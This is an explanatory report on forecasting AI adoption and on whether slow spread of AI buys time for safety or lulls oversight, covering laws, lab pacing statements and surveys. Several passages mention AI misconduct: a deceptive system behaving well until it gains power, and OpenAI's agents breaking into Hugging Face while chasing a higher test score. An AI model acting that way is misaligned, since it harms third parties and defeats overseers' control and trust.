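This example again uses E = 60%, with p = 1% and q = 10% a month. The table compares it with a constant h of 3%.

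| | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant h of 3% | 18% | 31% | 40% |
| With copying | 11% | 32% | 49% |

Copying slows adoption at the start and speeds it up in the middle. Someone who measured 4.5% use after six months in the copying case would estimate h at about 1.3% and predict 16% use after two years, about half the true figure.

Copying should matter most where people can't judge a product without trying it and rely on colleagues who have, or where each new user makes the product more useful to others. Programmers see each other's tools and often talk about them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash probably does so alone, where nobody can learn from the example. When a company pushes a feature to everyone in an update, copying adds almost nothing to its spread.

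*The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007) lists several limits. The basic model suits products without close rivals, keeps the number of potential users (E) fixed, and leaves out bad word of mouth. These assumptions don't fit chatbots well, and E in particular should rise with each better AI model. Forecasters also usually take p and q from older products that succeeded, since little is known about the sales of those that failed, and this makes any new product look promising.

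Falling prices or better versions of a product can produce an S-shaped adoption curve, as they probably did with tractors, so the shape alone doesn't prove that people are copying one another.

### Where forecasts go wrong

The most common mistake is to treat the date a capability arrives as the date it is deployed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it arrives before 2100, the median expert on the paper's panel forecast 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) forecast 2047.

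These forecasts are for when the system goes on sale, though they are easy to misquote as dates when AI will be doing everyone's office work. The definition allows it to cost up to five times as much as the human labour it matches, and few firms would replace a $50-an-hour accountant with a system costing $250 an hour. Full deployment could therefore come well after the milestone. A great deal of partial deployment will come before it, because firms can use a system for some tasks before it beats top professionals at everything.

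A forecast can be accurate about AI technology and still be wrong about its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay called *What 2026 looks like*. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* calls the essay's predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but says its predictions about society were mostly wrong, even in direction. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stake in that verdict, but Kokotajlo conceded the point on a podcast.

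It is also an error to count sign-ups as use or, at work, to count everyone whose employer has bought the tool as a user. Allen reports that in November 2025 about 78% of the American workforce was employed by firms that had adopted AI, about 41% had used generative AI for work, and 12% had used it every day in the previous week. The 78% is an upper limit on access, and a forecaster who took it as current use would conclude that the spread of AI at work was nearly over. The headline that half of American employees use AI at work has a milder version of this problem because, as Tom's Hardware explained, it includes people who used it at all during the year.

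Other forecasters take the adoption lag from a single historical case. With AI, those who expect adoption to take decades usually choose electricity, while those who expect it to be faster usually choose ChatGPT's first two months. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested the method on 21 products launched in the United States after 1995, such as digital cameras and smartphones. They forecast each product's yearly sales with Bass curves taken from older products.

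Forecasts based on the single most similar older product had an average error of about 65% of the new product's average sales. Choosing the older product at random gave an error of 69%, and the difference could easily be chance. Averaging several older products reduced the error to between 50 and 60%, with little improvement beyond five or six products. Even these figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers used later data to set the eventual size of each market.

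Goodwin and colleagues also found that imitation was stronger for the newer products than expected from the older ones. If that trend has continued, lags borrowed from old technologies will be too long. But they studied consumer electronics, which people can plug in and use, so their finding is weak evidence about technologies that need a factory or an office to change first.

Finally, forecasters trust measures that a vendor has chosen. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had reached more than a billion active users. CTV News pointed out that this figure covered all of the company's AI products, including its programming agent Codex. On 13 August, in a notice about a new executive, OpenAI (2026) gave the figure as a billion weekly users of its "products". Neither number is comparable with the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users the company had reported in February. OpenAI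 has no duty to keep its definitions constant, and the difference may be small here, but a growth rate calculated across a change of definition partly reflects that change.

### Forecasts whose dates have passed

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might write essentially all of it in twelve. Fore (2025) reported in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* that this could eliminate thousands of jobs.

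Amodei's forecast had not come true by its first deadline, September 2025. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found it nowhere near true across the industry. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) charitably took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone, and doubted that it was true even there seven months after he made it.

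The forecast later came much closer to being right. The blog Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returned to it on 13 March 2026, a year after the blog's writer had saved it, expecting to laugh at it. The writer now thought AI might well be generating 90% of new lines of code, and perhaps more. This is an informed impression, not a measurement. If it's right, the 90% forecast was about six months late, a small error compared with the decades that separate views on how fast AI will spread.

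In March 2025, the model would have given a forecaster reason to doubt Amodei's forecast. Going from nothing to 90% of a population in six months takes an h of about 32%, even if everyone is eligible. But Amodei was forecasting the share of code written by AI, not the share of programmers using it. A few developers running agents all day can produce more code than a large number who work by hand, so AI's share of lines can pass 90% while many programmers have barely changed how they work. The boldest adopters dominate that measure, which is probably why the forecast was only months late. It would have been a much worse forecast of how many programmers depend on AI, or of how much faster software gets finished.

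OpenAI wanted a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and got there about seven months late, according to *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (TNW, 2026). The app had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million in October and 900 million the following February. Growth slowed from about 50 million users a month for most of 2025 to about 25 million a month over the winter, and about 20 million a month after that.

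A constant h produces this kind of slowdown, because the same fraction of a shrinking pool is fewer people each month. Competition is another explanation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) mentions gains by Anthropic and continuing subscriber losses. Either way, the target required growth to speed up in the autumn of 2025. Even at the earlier pace of 50 million a month, the app would not have reached a billion until February.

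American firms have forecast their own AI use more accurately. The Census Bureau regularly asks them whether they use AI and whether they expect to in six months. *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that industries' predictions were on average within 2 percentage points of actual use. At first, use grew more slowly than firms expected, then faster, and recently at about the expected rate.

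An error of two percentage points is large when only about 5% of firms use AI, as in early 2024, but modest when 20% do. TechInformed reported that late in 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. About 18% already used it when they answered, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 3 points, while the firms missed by about 1. Firms in finance and professional services still underestimated how much their own AI use would grow.

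The size of the error in the earliest forecasts is less clear. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*, however, cites an increase of nearly half, from 3.7% to 5.4%, between September 2023 and February 2024. The two sources may cover slightly different periods, and with shares this small, a difference of a few tenths of a point changes whether the forecast was too high or too low.

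The Census question also changed in November 2025, from use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function. Reported use almost doubled. In manufacturing it rose by 159%, according to Allen, with no reason to think that factories had suddenly changed. Scoring an older forecast against the new series will therefore make it look far too low, even if it was accurate for the original question.

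### What should change a forecast early

Firms' plans are the most useful early sign of business use. Economic Innovation Group, an American policy organisation, noticed that the share of firms expecting to use AI began rising faster in August 2024, while actual use kept to its earlier trend until the start of 2025. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December 2025 to early May 2026, 17 to 20% of firms used AI and 20 to 23% expected to within six months. If that gap closed because plans stopped rising, growth would probably slow about half a year later. The 2024 rise is only one example of plans predicting use, though, and a change in survey wording can break the series on expected use as easily as the one on actual use.

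For consumers, the sign to look for is a company preparing to turn a capability on for everybody, for example through a test in one country or a price cut that makes it cheap enough to give away. Once the default has changed, the number of people still using the capability two months later is a better measure of adoption than the launch-week figure, which will be high whether or not people keep using it.

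Daily use is the best early sign that AI is taking over more of people's work. In the year to November 2025, the share of American workers using generative AI every day rose by 32%, almost exactly as fast as the share using it at all. So the typical user wasn't becoming more dependent on it. If daily use starts growing much faster than total use, forecasts of AI-assisted hours should rise even if few people have started using AI.

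There is also a published forecast for assisted hours. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a page on a prediction-market site, quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel as expecting 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The 2025 figure looks low, since the survey had already measured about 4.1% in 2024. The later figures are close to what continued growth of 28% a year would give, which is about 8% in mid-2027 and 17% in mid-2030. So the experts' median forecast is roughly that growth will continue at the same rate. A reading above 10% by mid-2027 would be strong evidence against that forecast if several quarters agreed, but a single reading can mean little, as the erratic series for scientists shows.

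News of a better model should change the forecast too, but mostly through E. In spring 2026 the same panel predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median prediction was 3.4 hours, when the best model managed 1.5. Before the survey closed, one of Anthropic's models had reached 3.1 hours. A forecaster who saw that result should raise E for the jobs that had just become possible. Raising h as well would need a separate reason, such as a simpler way to start or a colleague's example.

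## The case that slow spread buys time for safety work

Some writers on AI policy think slow adoption makes everyone safer. If AI does most of its harm once many people use it, a long gap between a lab's first success and everyday use gives people outside the lab time to prepare.

### How delay could make AI safer

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it rather than when labs develop it. A faulty medical model, for example, hurts no patients until a hospital relies on it. They therefore worry less than many people do about how fast models improve.

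They also expect organisations to hand over important work in stages, because a system has to do well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. In their example, an owner tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot takes the order literally, it may break traffic laws or steal, and the owner will shut it down long before anyone puts a similar system in charge of something important.

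The argument that slow spread buys time for safety work is a good answer to the fear that a powerful system will misread a command, but a weaker one to the fear of a deceptive system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop doing so. Such a system would pass all the early tests, however many years they took. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

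The argument also relies on people learning from small failures. Narayanan, in his published debate with Ajeya Cotra (Cotra and Narayanan), compares this to building up an immune system. If weak models spread first, people can develop defences and strengthen them as the models improve. If a safety measure holds back the whole problem until it fails, people first meet the problem at full strength. Cotra would also like AI to need a lot of real-world practice, because the worst harms would then appear in smaller forms first, but she isn't confident that it will.

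Laws can follow failures too. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock-market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. Regulators of self-driving cars could revoke a company's licence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think losing its licence is a big part of why Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. But these are easy cases for the argument, because regulators can see and stop whoever trades on an exchange or drives on a public road, which they can't do with people using a model that anybody can download.

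When AI spreads slowly, faults also take longer to find, but they happen fewer times before they are fixed. Suppose a fault appears once in a million uses, and engineers need 30 days to fix it after they first see it. At 10,000 uses a day, it takes about 100 days to appear, and there is roughly a one-in-four chance that it happens again before the fix. At 10 million uses a day, it appears on the first day and happens about 300 more times before the fix. Slow spread has this benefit only if somebody recognises and reports the first failure.

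Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that time isn't enough by itself. Pedestrian deaths on British roads have fallen partly because governments set speed limits and ran safety campaigns, not only because pedestrians became more careful. The researchers use "adaptation" to mean changes that reduce the harm from an AI capability, taking its existence and availability as given.

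They describe harm as a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it dangerously, something goes wrong, and wider damage follows. Adaptation works on the last three steps. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons maker's staff into giving away access to its files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which prevents some attempts. It can train staff to spot the emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful thief learns less.

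### Release, access and habit

Three delays separate a lab's first success from everyday use, and each postpones different risks. The release lag is the time between a lab developing a capability and offering it to customers. The access lag is the time from then until almost anyone can get the capability cheaply, including people the company would refuse to serve. The habit lag is the time from then until people routinely use it.

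The delay between building a model and releasing it can matter a good deal. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in issue 467 of his newsletter *Import AI* (2026) that OpenAI solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science with an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Governments can also hold products back. According to Fortune (2026), export controls interrupted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for weeks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached customers late and in stages.

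| Delay | Who can use the capability | Risks it postpones | Risks it doesn't postpone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release lag | The lab | Misuse and accidents among customers | Accidents inside the lab, theft of the model |
| Access lag | Customers, under the company's controls | Misuse by people who can't get round those controls | Accidents among customers, misuse by capable states |
| Habit lag | Almost anyone, though most people don't | Over-reliance on AI at work, job losses | Deliberate misuse by people who seek it out |

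Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, focuses on the access lag. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she calls this gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare.

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She thinks this confuses two goals. Governments can realistically track the most advanced models, because training one takes an enormous amount of computing. They can't permanently restrict a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, because the cost of reproducing it falls so fast. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a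 couple of years later. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and that two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. AI companies can keep their newest models private for a while and delay releasing open versions. Researchers can also get better at predicting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation can start before any lab releases them or even has them. In 2025, she thought the buffer for AI help with making known pathogens had already begun.

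The buffer may now be shorter than Toner expected. In May 2026, in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that publicly available capabilities trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, since Toner was describing how long it takes before a model can run on a home computer. But an attacker who can rent a server doesn't need to wait until the model runs on a home computer.

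Ordinary users' habits don't give society more time to prepare for deliberate misuse. Most ChatGPT users rarely chose a reasoning model, but that isn't evidence of how soon a determined criminal would learn to use one. Slow changes in habit matter most for harms that come from dependence on AI. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of officials and companies gradually leaving important decisions to AI until people can no longer oversee them. People who keep making decisions the old way out of habit delay that outcome.

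Narayanan and Kapoor accept this limit. The journalist Derek Thompson had agreed with them that AI would change the job market slowly, but said this was no comfort about cyberattacks or biological weapons. They replied that they had always made separate arguments about economic effects and misuse. They expect gradual economic effects because AI spreads slowly, but an attacker can skip the process of organisational adoption. Their case on misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

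### Defenders are adopters too

A hospital that wants protection from AI-written attacks has to buy new software, get it approved and train its staff to use it. The same steps slow every other use of AI. Slow adoption can therefore make the world less safe, because it delays defenders but not attackers.

The model from the forecasting section shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 hospitals need a new defensive tool, and 3% of those without it adopt it each month. If attackers get the matching capability after a year, 306 hospitals will have the tool by then. If attackers take two years, 519 will have it. But if 20% of the remaining hospitals adopted the tool each month, 738 would have it after six months, more than the slower rate reaches in two years.

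Two of Toner's suggestions would speed defenders up. One is a large programme to warn the operators of power grids and similar systems and help them change their practices. The other is to build new defensive abilities into widely used software before attackers get the same abilities.

The second suggestion is to use inertia to help defenders. When a browser or email service blocks malicious sites automatically, even people who have never thought about security are protected. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour this kind of defence against phishing. A hospital's custom records system is harder to protect because no outside company can update it overnight.

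### Investing in resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restricting who can have powerful AI. They define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, which includes both making harm less likely after a shock and limiting the damage when harm occurs. They argue that a restriction is a single barrier, which fails all at once if someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one.

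Their 2025 essay groups resilience policies into four kinds. Some protect society generally, for example by supporting a free press. Others build the ability to respond, for example by developing technical expertise in government. A third group includes early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They think these three will help whatever AI turns out to be. The last group, which includes encouraging competition and openly released models, spreads defensive tools widely, but they concede that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. That is a strong objection to this part of the plan for anyone who thinks such a system is likely.

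Their main evidence is the history of computer security. In the early years of the internet, worms (self-copying programs) did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded with better operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Tools that find flaws automatically, at a scale no person could match, have been free for years, but they became mainly defensive because defenders have better access to their own systems.

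This history supports resilience, but much of the defence came after the damage. Recovering from a crashed website is a poor guide to recovering from an engineered pandemic. For biological threats, the two point to later steps that an attacker still has to complete, such as buying materials and learning laboratory skills. Governments could make those steps harder now, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Narayanan himself told Cotra that the world was in a terrible position on pandemics even without AI.

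Toner sees limits to what adaptation can do. She is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. A new technique might also make models that are already widespread much better at hacking, leaving no time to adapt. She leaves the risk of AI systems escaping human control out of her argument, since people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

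### What lawmakers did with the time

Whether delay helps depends on what people do with it, and the record so far is mixed. An earlier issue of Clark's newsletter gives examples of AI progress. In August 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could get a four-legged robot to carry out a set of tasks. The model failed completely on its own, and people working with its help took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one of the tasks by itself in under ten minutes. On a test of rebuilding whole programs without seeing their code, the same model took 14 hours to finish a job that would take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

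The robot went from failure to near-complete success in nine months. The table shows this alongside the main American laws on the most advanced AI models.

| Date | AI | Law |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 fails the robot tasks | – |
| September 2025 | – | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | – | New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| January 2026 | – | SB 53 takes effect |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.7 does nearly all the robot tasks alone | – |
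| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into another company's systems | Illinois enacts SB 315 |
| January 2027 | – | The RAISE Act and the first parts of SB 315 take effect |
| January 2028 | – | Independent audits begin in Illinois |

California's SB 53 was one of several state AI laws that took effect on 1 January 2026 (Schmidt, *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*). Illinois modelled much of its own law on California's and New York's, but added yearly outside audits, which neither of those requires (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Under the Illinois law, the largest developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes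 AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). This duty applies even during the release lag, before customers have access to a model.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers sell their models everywhere (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). So the law has partly caught up, and it includes the incident reports and whistleblower protections on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. Illinois's audits start almost 18 months after the governor signed the bill, about twice as long as the robot tasks took to go from impossible to nearly solved, but this delay matters less than it seems because auditors will examine whatever models exist by then. The larger gap is that the duties fall on AI developers, so a school or power company is no better protected unless it also makes changes of its own.

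The federal government has spent much of the same period trying to restrain the states. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an order that aimed to discourage state AI rules and called for a single national framework, Morrison Foerster (2025) reported. The order didn't cancel any state law, but it led to a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The task force had filed no cases when the law firm Baker Botts published *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*.

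In June 2026 a second order set up voluntary federal cybersecurity reviews of advanced models. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the policy and asked Congress to make the reviews compulsory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor had written in May, when such an order was still a rumour, that evaluations before release could give defenders more time if the government ran them well.

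Members of Congress have drafted stronger measures. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and reports one safety group's criticism that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would give AI firms a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Both were still drafts when these reports appeared.

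The European Union passed its AI Act earlier, in June 2024. As adopted, the Act set rules for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025 and for most high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready.

Narayanan and Kapoor call US federal policy on resilience underwhelming, and point out that the government has done nothing concrete even where all sides agree, such as on transparency and audits. They suspect that resilience is unpopular with politicians because it needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. If they are right, slower spread of AI wouldn't help much by itself.

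### The labs ask for an option to slow down

Anthropic argued in a June 2026 report that the world would benefit from being able to slow or "temporarily pause" advanced AI development so that society and safety research could keep up. It added that rivals would race ahead if one company stopped alone (Philstar, 2026).

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and more than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They asked the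 US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easy to sign but also means it commits the companies to nothing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi defends this as the strongest wording that so many senior people would accept. He also quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google.

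Slow adoption can't give the signatories the time they want, because a lab can automate its research before it releases anything. Pacing would delay the capability itself, which would give researchers, legislators and defenders longer to prepare for every later stage.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the statement understates the danger. He doubts that security measures or better oversight would help once AI systems start improving themselves, so he thinks extra time helps only if people use it to decide not to build such systems. Nick, a commenter whom thezvi also quotes, makes a more hopeful argument. He used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, an early and weak language model, would have changed nothing. Now that AI agents have made the best safety researchers he knows much faster, he thinks an extra six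 months might decide the outcome. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason to save any pause for when researchers have the best tools to use it.

The statement came days after OpenAI's agents, while trying to score higher on a security test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sam Altman then said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, so a lab can slow down alone, at least after such an incident.

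The Trump administration opposes slowing down, arguing that China wouldn't pause either, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In early September, the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI safety laws instead asked the labs to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing, in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

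## The case that slow spread lulls oversight

Extra time helps only if voters, legislators and regulators see a reason to use it, and some people who work on AI think slow spread keeps them from seeing one. They argue that nothing seems urgent while most people use AI to write emails and look things up, even as the systems that could do serious harm improve where few outsiders can see them. In their view, faster spread would alarm people sooner and lead them to prepare.

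OpenAI made part of this case in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). It observed that computers could now converse like people, a milestone discussed for decades, but that daily life had mostly carried on as before. It added that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, contrast two people. A mid-career manager has little time to experiment, uses AI for searches and emails, and doesn't understand the fuss. An Anthropic data scientist watches new models beat expectations all day. The labs also have new models weeks before the public does, and early training results for later ones months ahead. So insiders' warnings are often about things that nobody outside the labs can check.

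The switching rule makes this plausible, because people know only what they have tried. Hardly any of ChatGPT's free users used a reasoning model when it took an extra click, so most of them must have formed their opinion of AI from the weaker model.

AI companies also gain from the argument, since warning people that they underestimate the technology also advertises it. VandeHei and Allen report that critics see the labs' warnings as hypocrisy or marketing. That is a good reason to check the argument against surveys, including some that no AI company paid for.

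### What people think AI can do

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked the American public and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions. For eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, they asked when AI would be able to match a skilled expert, whether or not any company would use it that way. According to Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August 2026, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 employees that month.

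The two groups disagreed about the future, with 91% of staff and 39% of the public expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But they largely agreed about what AI could already do, which counts against the simple form of the complacency argument. If people underrated AI because they judged it by the version they habitually use, the public's answers about the present should have been well below the staff's.

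A narrower version of the argument is still plausible. People may judge today's AI fairly accurately but misjudge how fast it is improving, because someone who uses the same few features every week doesn't see much change. Employed adults expected, on average, that AI would be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. The groups' experience of using AI also differs. Among adults who use it at work, 26% said a task took a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of the staff.

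But the gap doesn't necessarily mean the public is wrong. People who join an AI company probably expected a lot from AI before they got there. On the other hand, OpenAI published a large batch of new mathematical results from an internal model in October, which makes the staff's answer look less extravagant than it did in August.

The public's 39% may also be too high, because the researchers left out adults who said they didn't know. Between 12 and 21% gave that answer, depending on the question. If a fifth did on this one, about 31% of all the adults asked expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff couldn't choose "don't know", though they could skip a question.

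An earlier survey also found little sign that people underrate current AI. Anthropic (2026) paid the polling firm YouGov to question 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Across 14 kinds of work, the share who said AI was at least as good as people ranged from 44% for service and support to 75% for research. Some of the 75% may have taken "research" to mean looking things up, but they were still taking AI seriously.

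### Who worries, and about what

In Anthropic's survey, the people who used AI least worried most, which is the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity made people complacent. Of people who never used AI at work, 70% worried about job losses and 62% feared becoming unable to think without AI, compared with 54% and 46% of those who used it every day. The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home worried less than the general public about every harm the survey listed.

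Anthropic's two explanations are that using AI may reassure people and that optimists may take it up first. If use does reassure people, faster spread would calm more of them, contrary to the complacency argument.

The survey does support a different complaint, that people worry about harms they already know. Job losses were the top concern, followed by dependence on AI and misinformation, and Anthropic notes that people had all of these fears about earlier technologies. Respondents mentioned criminals and surveillance more often than AI "going rogue". Privacy and child safety were the only areas where most people wanted the government to play more than a minimal role. An official who followed these priorities might never have time for the risks that worry the labs' own researchers.

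Yet when pollsters ask about those risks directly, many people say they believe in them. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post about the poll, notes that 85% of chatbot users in the same survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. It gives the hypothetical example of someone who reads that AI might kill everyone and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to draft an email. Many people seem to believe in the danger and fear it without changing what they do, much as people with strong routines can fully intend to act differently and still carry on as before.

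*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports similar results from an Elon University poll. In May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a chatbot or similar tool in the previous week, up from 52% in early 2025. Of those polled, 69% thought AI would weaken the bonds between people, and only 16% expected that it would never affect them significantly.

These surveys cover the public, not legislators. We have to infer legislators' beliefs from what they say and do, and some of them said a lot in September 2026.

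### Alarm without mass job losses

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. His post had 142 million views within about a day and a half, according to VandeHei and Allen. Anthropic's head of alignment science replied that he put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10%. In the same week OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and compulsory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

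Politicians of both parties responded within a day or so. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had been one of the loudest supporters of racing China, called the risks frightening and said AI needed guardrails.

Nothing dramatic had happened to most people's jobs. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described reduced hiring but few layoffs. So AI alarmed people even though they hadn't seen it transform the economy. This is a serious problem for the view that modest everyday use keeps the public and its representatives quiet.

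It is less clear how much anyone's beliefs changed. A year earlier, more than half of Americans had already told YouGov that AI might well destroy humanity. Morning Consult repeated its August questions with 7,613 adults on 17–24 September, soon after the news broke. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, which is probably too much to be chance. But the economic growth that the median person's answers implied for 2030 barely moved, from 5.4% to 5.6%. In October, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported an index of feeling about AI, based on more than 7,300 adults, that stood at 42 out of 100, where a low score is negative, but a single reading can't show a change. Attention clearly rose in the autumn, and politicians respond to attention as well as to beliefs.

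The alarm also began with insiders. Coxon had to resign and write a post that happened to spread, and officials in Washington were already nervous because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. A system of oversight that depends on employees quitting in public will miss whatever they keep to themselves. Defenders of the complacency argument can fairly say that the public became alarmed because somebody told it about the labs, and that ordinary experience of AI would not have had that effect.

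### The labs as early adopters

Average use can grow slowly while the users who matter most for risk move far ahead. The AI labs are the best-documented example. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August the research staff's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

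OpenAI updated its figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use of agents in October would have cost $2,400, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported a figure of $23,000 for the researcher at the 90th percentile.

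Success rates are more informative than running time, because an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working without help, finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may have come from researchers learning which jobs to hand over, and OpenAI can't separate that from improvement in the agents.

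Anthropic, using a different measure, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate, which is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

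The share of American work hours that AI assists has been rising by less than one percentage point every six months. An official who watched only this figure would have seen almost no change while one leading lab went from giving its model almost no work to letting it lead a quarter of the work.

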